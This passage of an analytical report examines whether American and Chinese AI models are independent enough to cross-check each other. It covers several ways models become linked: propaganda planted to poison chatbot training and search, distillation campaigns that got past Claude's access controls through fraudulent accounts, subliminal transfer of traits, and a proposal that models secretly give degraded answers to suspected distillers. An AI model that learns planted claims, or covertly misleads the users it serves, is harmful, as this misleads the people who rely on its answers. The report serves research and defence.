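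That count includes only pages on the outlets' own websites. In Waight and colleagues' data, 1.64% of the Chinese documents matched, and 12% of those were pages on known government and news sites, which is also about 0.2% of all the Chinese documents. So counting by web address may find only about an eighth of the Chinese text that a search for copied passages finds. The English figure is probably too low as well, though nobody knows by how much. Li and colleagues also point out that private companies dominate the American media, and a count of state outlets leaves them out.

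Waight and colleagues found no clear difference between Chinese and English prompts on questions about the United States and Britain, so the models don't seem to flatter American institutions more in English. But this test would not detect a pro-American lean that was equally strong in both languages. The questions were also about leaders and political systems, such as whether a given leader is a dictator. They didn't cover whether sanctions work or whether an ally would fight, and analysts can share a mistake on those questions without wanting to flatter anyone.

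Among the state and public media pages in FineWeb's English crawls, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the recent increase happened because independent broadcasters blocked the crawlers. The figures use each outlet's 2025 status, which counts Voice of America as controlled, but the rise is nearly as steep with the 2022 classification. A developer in either country who relies on recent crawls will get less BBC reporting relative to reporting from RT, the Russian state broadcaster.

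### Text planted for AI models

Waight and colleagues believe the influence they found has so far been unintentional, since the Chinese state wrote its articles for people. Other groups appear to write for machines. The best-known example is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, concluded that the network seemed aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. *Kreml, Hasbara i chatboty* (Boliński, 2026) describes Israeli content mills that may also target chatbots.

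Planted text can reach an answer if a model learns it during training or if a chatbot's search tool finds it when the user asks a question. The evidence for the first route is thin. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's disinformation research lab, reported that Common Crawl held 37 pages from the network's English site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The number grew fast, but it is still tiny next to the two billion pages in each monthly release.

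DFRLab couldn't test whether models had learned these pages, because the large open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, predates most of them. It looked for older propaganda instead. The model reproduced, almost word for word, an RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. But it reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. For the most part, Common Crawl saved only empty pages from Glassbridge, a Chinese operation whose websites load their articles with scripts that the crawler doesn't run. It did save a press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, which was on a site the crawler could read.

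DFRLab's prediction that the Pravda pages will almost certainly skew future models goes beyond this evidence. Reciting an article when given its first sentence is different from presenting its claims as true, and nobody has shown that planted pages changed a commercial model's answers through training.

There is more evidence about search, but the results vary widely. In March 2025 the company NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in about a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticised that report for not publishing all its questions, and for including in its count some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. The paper's own test, in April 2025, used 13 questions and collected 416 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually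 with a warning or as one of several conflicting reports.

Nearly all the citations appeared in answers about obscure details that reputable outlets hadn't covered. The researchers call such gaps data voids, and consider them a better explanation for the citations than successful manipulation. The two explanations can both be true, since a propagandist can fill a gap on purpose.

Two more recent tests found higher rates. The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, and only 52% rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), which used topics with little or no mainstream coverage, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites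 in about 70% of their answers.

The choice of topics probably explains much of the difference between 5% and 70%. Planted text competes with good reporting on a well-covered subject, but it may be all that the search tool finds on an obscure one. Many strategic questions are obscure, such as who really controls a small militia or what a remote airfield can handle.

The articles a model consults can also change its answers. Li and colleagues asked four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, and gave them articles to consult. Wikipedia articles usually brought the answers closer to the reference answer, which also came from Wikipedia. State media articles moved the answers further from it in eight of the 16 set-ups and closer in two. When each model was given only one claimant's articles, its answers differed more between languages, and that country's English-language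 articles had the strongest effect.

An American and a Chinese model that both search the web may find the same planted page and agree because of it. Neither the April 2025 test nor GDI's included a Chinese model, so nobody knows how often this happens. The user can reduce the risk by turning off search for one of the two models, or by checking whether both cite the same page.

Planted text that a model learned in training is harder to deal with, because the user can't see where the answer came from. Developers can filter it out before training. *TildeOpen LLM*, the report on an open model for European languages, describes removing the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions, and filtering Russian-language pages on topics where Russian law suppresses dissent. If only one of two developers does this, the planted claim will show up as a disagreement between their models, which a cross-check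 is meant to find.

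## Chinese models trained on American outputs, and American products built on Chinese models

Two models are more closely linked when one is trained on the other's answers or built on the other's weights than when both learn from the same web pages. American companies and agencies accuse Chinese developers of training on American models' answers, and several American companies have built products on Chinese models' weights. In either case, an analyst who compares an American and a Chinese answer may be comparing a model with a partial copy of itself.

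### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer writes many prompts and sends them to a stronger model, the teacher. The developer collects the answers, often with the step-by-step reasoning behind them, and discards the bad ones, such as code that fails a test. It then adjusts the parameters of its own model, the student, until the student predicts the teacher's text well. The student then answers similar prompts much as the teacher would.

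The teacher can also grade the student's answers. The student writes several, the teacher scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The student then learns to write the kinds of answers the teacher scores highly, without copying any of the teacher's sentences.

A developer learns more from the teacher's probabilities than from its answers. Suppose a sentence begins "The island could hold out for several", and the teacher gives "weeks" a probability of 60%, "months" 30% and "days" 10%. A developer who has the teacher's weights can read all three probabilities at once and train the student to match them, so the student also learns the teacher's uncertainty. With only the answers, the developer sees one word at a time and would have to repeat the prompt many times to estimate the percentages. Companies that sell access to closed models usually return text with few or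 no probabilities, so developers who copy those models probably work mostly from answers.

Distillation is a standard technique that developers often use on their own models. In January 2025 DeepSeek published six small models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model. Some were based on Alibaba's Qwen and others on Meta's Llama. An American company pretrained the Llama versions and a Chinese model helped produce their later training data, so calling them American or Chinese is only roughly accurate.

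### The accusations

Anthropic made the most detailed accusation in February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It reported that three Chinese developers had held over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the developers had used resellers that spread requests across many accounts.

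| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts were aimed at |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps), use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, image recognition |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, "censorship-safe" versions of political queries |

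Anthropic traced the accounts through IP addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. So large a share of ordinary customers would be unlikely to switch that quickly.

The reported totals grew during the year. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, describes a June disclosure in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba. By September, when Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its count for Alibaba was over 151 million exchanges between May and July, according to the radio station WDEZ. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or roughly 850 per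 account. The June and September figures cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together.

In January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs. The NSA, CISA and FBI made a similar accusation in September 2026 against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government probably knew about it.

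The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, before GPT-5 (August) and Sonnet 4.5 (September). The agencies may have had later versions of V3 in mind, but their list isn't a reliable guide to which American models were used to train which Chinese ones.

In its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek acknowledged that pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not deliberately added such text in pretraining. SCSP notes that Alibaba has denied a separate allegation about chip supply. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that Beijing threatened "countermeasures" if Washington tried to constrain Chinese models.

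Each side has something to gain. Anthropic competes with these developers and used its February announcement to argue for export controls on chips. The US government wants to protect the American lead, while the Chinese government would like Chinese progress to look home-grown. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the public reacted sceptically, partly because Anthropic had itself paid authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of their books.

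For a cross-check, the user needs to know how much the Chinese models learned from the American ones, not whether the copying was fair. The evidence for how much they learned is much weaker than the evidence that copying took place. SCSP points out that the exchange counts are the companies' own allegations, and that test scores can't separate Chinese engineering from gains due to distillation.

American outputs probably affect Chinese models mainly through post-training. If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges contain 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 15 trillion in the FineWeb dataset, and 151 million exchanges would equal about 1% of it. That is little text for pretraining but a lot for post-training, judging by DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. The agencies state that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it released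 in July 2026, the month after Anthropic released Fable 5. That short interval also suggests the data was used in post-training.

According to WDEZ, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed live customer conversations to Claude and trained on its replies. If the customers received those replies too, some people who thought they were consulting Kimi were actually reading Claude, which could directly affect a cross-check. Users can rule this out by running the downloaded model themselves.

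The agencies also advise American companies to subtly alter their answers to accounts they suspect of distillation. A Chinese ministry using Claude through a reseller could easily look like such an account, and would then get deliberately worse advice without knowing it.

### What passes to the student

A student model can learn its teacher's methods or only its teacher's answers. Both raise its test scores, but learning the methods makes it more useful for cross-checking the teacher, while learning only the answers makes it less useful.

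Suppose an American model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a Chinese model answers 60% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The Chinese model's developer then uses distillation to raise the model's accuracy to 70%. In one version, the Chinese model learns better methods and its mistakes stay independent. In the other, it copies the American model's answers on half of the questions and answers the rest as before.

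| Chinese model | Right overall | American mistakes it contradicts | Correct American answers it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| After learning better methods | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| After copying half the answers | 70% | 30% | 20% |

The two distilled models have the same score, but one catches more than twice as many of the American model's mistakes. A benchmark that reports only the percentage of correct answers doesn't show this difference. Real distillation probably copies some answers and some of the method, and a copied method can have its own faults, such as assuming that the other side in a crisis is calculating rationally.

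The subject of the copied answers also matters, because if they all concern coding, the two models' mistakes on strategic questions may still be independent. The accusations mostly name reasoning, coding and agent skills as targets. This is mildly reassuring, but general reasoning skills could affect advice on any subject, and the agencies' list for DeepSeek also includes legal work, question answering and occupational writing, which are closer to an analyst's work.

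A model trained on another model's outputs is likely to pick up its style as well as its answers, because it learns to predict the other model's exact words. A Chinese model trained on Claude's outputs might therefore organise a policy memo the way Claude does, with the same sort of options and caveats. Readers could mistake this resemblance for agreement on substance.

Refusals pass to the student model only if the developer keeps them in the training data. A developer who wants the teacher model's skills has good reason to delete examples where the teacher refused to help. Anthropic expects illicitly distilled models to lack its safeguards, though it has an interest in stressing that danger.

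There is some evidence that Chinese models don't take on all the values of the American models they are trained on. The agencies list GPT-4o among the models whose outputs were used to train R1, yet when Waight and colleagues compared the two, R1's answers were almost always more favourable to China. The think tank CNAS (2026) assessed seven leading Chinese developers, five of which are also on the agencies' list, and concluded that their models' alignment with the Communist Party was deepening with every new release. Whatever these models learned from American ones, their developers still gave them Chinese state positions.

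Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to queries about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. If so, DeepSeek was using distillation to make its models less like Claude on subjects where users would expect them to differ.

A student model can also learn its teacher's factual mistakes. Developers can filter out many wrong answers on code and mathematics. If they collect answers to strategic questions at all, they can filter out few of the wrong ones, because those questions rarely have an answer key.

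### Hidden transfer of traits

Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a student model can also acquire traits that its teacher's text never mentions. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, trained a student on the lists, and asked the student for its favourite animal. It often named the teacher's.

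Cloud and colleagues found this effect when the teacher and student came from the same base model, or from bases with the same starting parameters, but generally not in other cases. Chinese developers that pretrain their own base models should therefore be largely protected from the effect, which could otherwise pass an American model's political leanings to a Chinese model through nothing but computer code.

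*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect is fragile even between copies of one model. LoRA is a form of post-training that saves computing resources by leaving a model's existing parameters alone and training a small set of extra ones. Its "rank" determines how many. The researchers trained students on 10,000 number lists at various ranks, mainly using a small Qwen model and a small model from Google.

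Before training, the Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training at rank 32 on lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves, the rate was 50.4%. But the training prompts all opened with a line introducing the model as Qwen, and the rate fell to 12.9% when the researchers left that line out of the test. The effect was weak at very low and very high ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

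These results make hidden transfer an unlikely route for political views, though they don't rule it out. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, using OpenAI's training service. OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works, so outsiders can't check whether the same explanation applies to those models.

None of this evidence shows that judgement on foreign policy passes from teacher to student. Nief and colleagues tested favourite animals, trees and bands, and the accusations concern what developers collected, not what their models then recommended. Researchers could test this directly with three copies of an open Chinese model. They would train one on an American model's coding answers and another on the same American model's foreign-policy answers, leave the third unchanged, and compare the advice all three give on the same crises.

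### American products on Chinese weights

American companies also build on Chinese models. The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) reported in November that American businesses already widely use Chinese open-weight models, and that much of this use is hard to track. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes the committees' three case studies.

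Airbnb, the home rental company, runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely American firms use these models.

The third case matters most for a cross-check, because the company sold the model under its own name. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified it.

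The two committee chairs wanted to make a case against Chinese models and are asking for a national effort to build American alternatives. Chinese industry experts quoted in *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, called the inquiry politically driven. But the three companies themselves supplied the main facts about their conduct, in documents and briefings to committee staff.

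Other products could well be in the same position. *Two Loops* (USCC, 2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, found in March that Qwen had the largest model ecosystem on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. A product can also switch to a different base model without changing its name. Constantin (2026) reported in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* that Cursor might drop Chinese models because of the geopolitical risk.

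None of the three companies sells strategic advice. But suppose an American firm sells a political risk assistant built on Qwen and doesn't disclose this. A ministry that checks the assistant's answers against Qwen's will find that they often agree, and might mistake this for agreement between an American model and a Chinese one.

The ministry could also misread the assistant's lean. Suppose it is initially 50% confident that American export controls are failing, and the assistant's answer is that they are. If the ministry expects an American lean, it may treat this answer as a statement against interest, six times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and become 86% confident. But if the assistant has kept the lean of the state-aligned Chinese model in the earlier example, the answer is only 1.36 times as likely if the claim is true, which justifies only 58% confidence. The firm's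 post-training might have reduced the lean, but the ministry can't allow for that until it knows the base model.

### Testing a model's lineage

The simplest approach is to ask the seller for records. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) advises companies to record each model's source, version, licence and file hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, so a matching hash shows that a company is using an unmodified copy of a known model. Any further training changes the hash, and then the buyer has to trust the seller's account. The House chairs have proposed an "AI bill of materials", which would help buyers trace the models behind a product.

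Asking the model who made it is much less reliable. The company can set the model's name in hidden instructions, and a model can pick up a wrong name from its training text. When DeepSeek's V3 came out in December 2024, it often called itself ChatGPT. This could have been due to distillation or to ChatGPT answers on the web. The NSA, CISA and FBI reported that MiniMax had tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, into believing it was a MiniMax product.

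If both sets of weights are available, a tester can compare them directly. Pretraining starts from random weights, so separately trained models don't resemble each other in detail. Post-training usually changes the weights only slightly, so a derived model stays close to its base. Someone could try to hide the connection by reordering parts of the network without affecting its answers, but a careful tester can allow for that. Comparing weights is probably the most reliable method, but sellers of closed products don't normally share them.

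When an outside tester has only the product's answers, they can give the product and the suspected base the same sentence openings and count how often both continue with the same word. They also need to know how often unrelated models match the suspected base. Suppose unrelated models match it on 40% of 1,000 openings. Chance would typically move that figure by only about 1.5 points, so a 50% match rate for the product would be strong evidence of a connection.

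Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena tried a test of this kind on more than 600 models in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025). The test identified 80 to 90% of the derived models, and 90 to 95% of its positive results were correct. The largest model tested had only 4 billion parameters, though, and the strongest Chinese open-weight models are hundreds of times larger. Extensive post-training would also make a product's answers less like those of its base model, and hidden instructions or a search tool could make the connection even harder to detect.

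A negative result is therefore only moderately reassuring. Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 20% chance that a product is built on Qwen, and uses a test that detects 85% of Qwen-derived models and wrongly flags 2% of others. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4%. If post-training had cut the detection rate to 50%, the chance would fall only to about 11%. The ministry would also have to repeat the test for every other likely base model.

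Comparing weights can't reveal distillation, because the student model starts from its own parameters. Comparing answers might, because distillation makes the student's answers more like the teacher's. But the tester couldn't easily tell whether a product was built on Kimi's weights or only trained on Kimi's answers. In either case, the user should be wary of using the product and Kimi to cross-check each other.

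## How often models from different developers make the same mistakes

Shared text, distillation and borrowed weights are reasons to expect American and Chinese models to make the same mistakes. Researchers have measured how often models share mistakes by giving many of them the same questions and comparing their wrong answers. Most of the questions come from exams, and only a few of the studies compare models by country.

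### Ways of measuring shared mistakes

The rate at which two models agree is not enough to show how often they make the same mistakes, because they also agree whenever both are right. If two models make errors independently and each is right 90% of the time, they agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), compared with 50% if each is right half the time.

A measure known as error consistency corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the largest amount possible:

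(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always fail on the same questions. The two advisers in the earlier example were each right 80% of the time and agreed on 84% of questions, compared with 68% expected by chance. Their result is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, the same as their error correlation. The two measures always match when the models are equally accurate.

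*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adapts the measure to multiple-choice exams. Its version, CAPA, counts two models as disagreeing when they pick different wrong options. It also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so two models that lean 51 to 49 in opposite directions don't count as complete opposites.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. With four options, models that picked a wrong one at random would match a third of the time.

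This matters for a cross-check because a user who sees two different answers can tell that something is wrong, even if both answers are wrong. Suppose the two advisers with an error correlation of 0.5 answer 100 questions with four options each. The first gets 20 wrong, and of those 20, the second gets eight right and 12 wrong. If they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, they disagree on about five of the 12, so the user sees a disagreement for 64% of the first adviser's mistakes. If they give the same wrong answer only a third of the time, the figure is 80%. On yes-or-no questions, where two wrong answers are always the same, it is 40%.

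### Results on exam questions

Kim and colleagues used data from two public leaderboards, which rank models by test scores. On the first, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, and on the second, 71 models had answered 14,042. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. On the second, the figures were 60% and 33%. The random rate is lower on the first leaderboard because most of its questions have ten options.

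Almost every pair of models chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. Shared training may not explain all of this, because exam writers choose wrong options that will tempt people. Two models trained on entirely separate text could still pick the same one.

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. On the smaller leaderboard, coming from the same company raised agreement on errors by only 2 percentage points. Accuracy had a much larger effect. For two models from different companies, agreement rose from 60% to about 74% if both were one standard deviation above average in accuracy, which means more accurate than roughly five in six models. On the larger leaderboard, a shared company added 7 points and a shared base architecture added 8.

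Goel and colleagues also found, in a study of 130 models, that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. The trend was stronger among models post-trained to follow instructions. An analyst who consults the strongest American model and the strongest Chinese one gets better answers than two mediocre models would give, but their mistakes are probably also more similar.

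Neither result shows whether models from the same country are more likely to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues' main regression had no variable for country, but they have published their data and code, so another researcher could add one. The small company effect is indirect evidence against a strong country effect, which should have raised agreement within companies too, since two models from the same company also come from the same country. But if few of the models were Chinese, most pairs from different companies would also share a country, and comparing them with same-company pairs would reveal little about the effect of country.

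*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) seems at first to contradict these findings. Yang and Wang measured how often models gave different answers on MMLU-Pro, an exam covering 14 subjects. Even among the top models, which all scored above 60%, pairs disagreed on 16% to 38% of the questions. They concluded that models with equal scores can make quite different errors.

Both findings can be true. Suppose two independent models each get 70% of ten-option questions right. Both are right on 49% of questions, and they pick the same wrong option on another 1%, so they disagree on 50%. A pair with the same scores that disagrees on only 38% is more alike than independent models, with a similarity of 0.24 on Goel and colleagues' scale if only the chosen answers count. A pair that disagrees on 16% has a similarity of 0.68. The choice of models can therefore make a large difference, even when their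 scores are the same.

A user might instead show the first model's answer to the second and ask whether it is right. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. A large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the exam, by 51% to 41%. The same bias appeared between models from different companies, so choosing a judge from the other country doesn't necessarily avoid it.

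### When every model is wrong

If every model in a group gets a question wrong, choosing among their answers can't produce the right one. So if all the models fail together on a share β of questions, a vote, or any other method that selects one of their answers, can be right on at most 1 − β of the questions (Chen, 2026, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*).

The models' accuracies and error correlations are enough to calculate β for a cross-check with two models, but not with three or more, as this invented example with 100 yes-or-no questions shows.

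| Questions on which | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Each model is wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Each pair is wrong together | 10 | 10 |
| All three are wrong | 10 | 0 |
| The majority is wrong | 10 | 30 |

In panel A, all three models fail on the same ten of 100 questions, and each also fails alone on ten others. In panel B, whenever one model makes a mistake, exactly one other makes the same mistake. Each model gets 20 questions wrong in both panels and shares ten of those mistakes with each of the other two, so comparing the models in pairs can't distinguish the panels. At least one model in panel B is right on every question, while panel A has a right answer on only 90. But a majority vote does worse in panel B, where it is right on only 70 questions, compared with 80 for any single model.

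Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4, Qwen3.7-Max and Kimi K2.7. In June 2026, Chen reported that all 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, a mathematics test. That was about two and a half times as many joint failures as the correlations between pairs of models predicted, which suggests that models from every company and country share some weaknesses.

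An audit in September overturned this result. According to the project's web page, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), all 17 joint failures were evaluation errors, so the corrected number is zero. Sixteen were grading errors, such as an answer key that had "x=5" in a form no model's answer could match. In the other case, the answer had been cut short.

A similar result for science questions also disappeared. Chen had removed the answer options from 79 multiple-choice questions and found ten that every model got wrong, but most of these made no sense without the options. At least one model correctly answered each of the 54 questions that still made sense. Across all the audited tests, every model still gets only one question wrong in common, and reviewers judged that question ambiguous.

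The audit is also a reason for caution about the other exam studies. Faulty answer keys could explain part of the rise in shared errors among accurate models, though nobody has shown how large a part. Suppose the key is wrong on three questions in 100, and two excellent models answer all 100 correctly. A researcher who trusts the key will record the same three mistakes for both models. Weaker models make many real mistakes, so those three questions would be a small share of their recorded errors.

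Correlations between pairs of models' errors sometimes predict well how often several models fail on the same question. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) compared 12 models on medical exam questions and found about as many of these joint failures as the correlations implied.

With the grading corrected, the main difficulty is knowing which model to trust. Chen gave a small model a description of each model's strengths and asked it to choose the best model for each question, but it chose the same one every time. Majority voting didn't help either. On MMLU-Pro, a vote of three models was on average 10 points less accurate than the best of the three. An analyst with a dozen answers to a strategic question may well have the right one and still be unable to identify it.

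### Whether mistakes follow national lines

A few studies include both American and Chinese models. Among 15 models from both countries, Chen found an average error correlation on MMLU-Pro of 0.40 between models of the same family and 0.38 between models of different families. Errors on that exam were therefore only slightly more independent when the models came from different developers.

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama a task closer to an analyst's work. The models had to decide what had happened in events that people bet on in prediction markets. The two American models, GPT-4o and Llama, had the least similar errors, with a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.58 for GPT-4o and DeepSeek and 0.69 for Llama and DeepSeek. The researchers suggest that open models, such as Llama and DeepSeek,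 may share more of their training data.

Three models are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that a foreign model isn't always the more independent one. When GPT-4o was wrong, DeepSeek was also wrong 65% of the time.

Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, compared DeepSeek-V3 with three American models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok-3-mini) on a non-political subject. Each model answered ten yes-or-no questions about 300 writing systems, such as whether the script runs from right to left. The models were right 75% to 82% of the time. Fukui also measured how strongly each model leaned towards a false yes or a false no on each question. These leanings were very similar for every pair of models, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.98.

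All four models gave the same wrong answer on 172 of the 3,000 items. Independent models with the same error rates would have done so on only five or six. Some of the difference arises because certain scripts are obscure and so hard for any model. But the four models also tended to err in the same direction, since they were about four times as likely to say a script had a feature it lacked as to miss one it had.

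The answer key is a problem here too, because 75 of the 172 items concern whether people used a script for religion, which historians can reasonably dispute. When Fukui excluded that question, the similarity between the models stayed high and 97 shared errors remained.

The very high correlations also come from averaging over many scripts, which hides individual mistakes and leaves the shared lean. In *Cultural Authenticity*, MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026) found correlations above 0.97 in a similar way when comparing how three American models misjudged what people in nine countries value in their own cultures. In Fukui's data, the models' knowledge of individual scripts correlated at only 0.37 to 0.58. A second model can therefore fill some of the first one's gaps in knowledge even if both lean the same way overall.

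In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the second model helps when both models see the same evidence. In their system, some models proposed quotations for or against a claim and another model audited the quotations. The team ran the system on 300 claims and compared its verdicts with those of a single model acting as judge. Using an auditor from a different model family did not make the system's verdicts more accurate or more independent of the judge's.

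In one study, the kind of mistake did depend on the developer's country. *CIBuzzBench* (2026) asked six models to choose English equivalents for Chinese internet slang. When GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were wrong, they most often chose an expression with a similar use but a different meaning or tone. Surprisingly, the Chinese models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max were more likely to wrongly choose a literal translation. An analyst interpreting a Chinese official's remark could benefit from using both countries' models, because they may misread it in different ways.

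### Whose values the models express

Two models can also give the same recommendation because they share values, without either making a factual mistake. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten Chinese and ten American models with two questionnaires. One asked how well 36 moral statements described the respondent, for example that children should learn loyalty to their country. The other used 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism are ever justifiable.

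Each model answered each questionnaire 20 times in each set-up. The researchers then compared the average answers with those of Chinese and American people, about 1,000 for the moral questionnaire and about 5,000 for the World Values Survey. They used a score that is 1 for an identical pattern of answers and 0 for an unrelated one.

Models from both countries resembled the American respondents more than the Chinese ones. On the World Values Survey, their similarity to Americans was on average 0.30 higher. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models (about 0.285) than for American ones (about 0.315). On the moral questionnaire, the researchers found no such difference between the two groups of models.

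The prompt affected the models' answers more than their country of origin did, though both effects were small. On the World Values Survey, asking in a group's own language raised the models' similarity to that group by about 0.04, as did telling the model that it was a national of the group's country. Being developed in that country raised a model's similarity by less than 0.01.

An American ministry therefore shouldn't treat a Chinese model's values as a guide to the Chinese public's. If it asks how Chinese families would feel about heavy casualties, for example, Kimi and Claude could both give an answer that is too American.

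These results are much weaker evidence about national interests. The researchers left out the survey's questions on security and political systems because many of them had no Chinese responses. Five models also refused to answer some of the remaining questions, so the main World Values Survey comparison covers only 15. Models that agree about divorce may still disagree about Taiwan, and Waight and colleagues found a wide gap on questions about China.

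### How far this applies to strategic questions

Models could make the same mistakes more or less often on strategic questions than on exam questions. An exam offers a short list of answers, while a strategist can recommend almost anything, so two mistaken models have more ways to differ on strategy. But exams cover settled knowledge that a developer can train for and check, while on a question such as whether an ally would fight, both models may repeat the same experts' conventional view.

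Forecasts are a better comparison because they concern uncertain events whose outcomes eventually become known. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked only American models (GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini) for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical for human forecasters. All three models tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen.

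The figure of 0.77 exaggerates how much the models have in common. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one forecaster always answers 50% and another always answers 60%. Both errors are lower by 1 when the event happens than when it doesn't, so they correlate perfectly, even if the two forecasters have no sources in common.

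Comparing different pairs of models on the same events is more informative, and *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) did this. On 1,152 events that came after the models' training data ended, the correlation was 0.75 among four Claude models and 0.53 between Claude and Qwen models. Qwen was therefore a more independent check on Claude than another Claude model was. But the two Qwen models were much smaller, so their size rather than their origin may explain the difference. For events before the training data ended, the correlation between Claude and Qwen was only 0.32, but 0.53 is the relevant figure because strategic questions are about the future.

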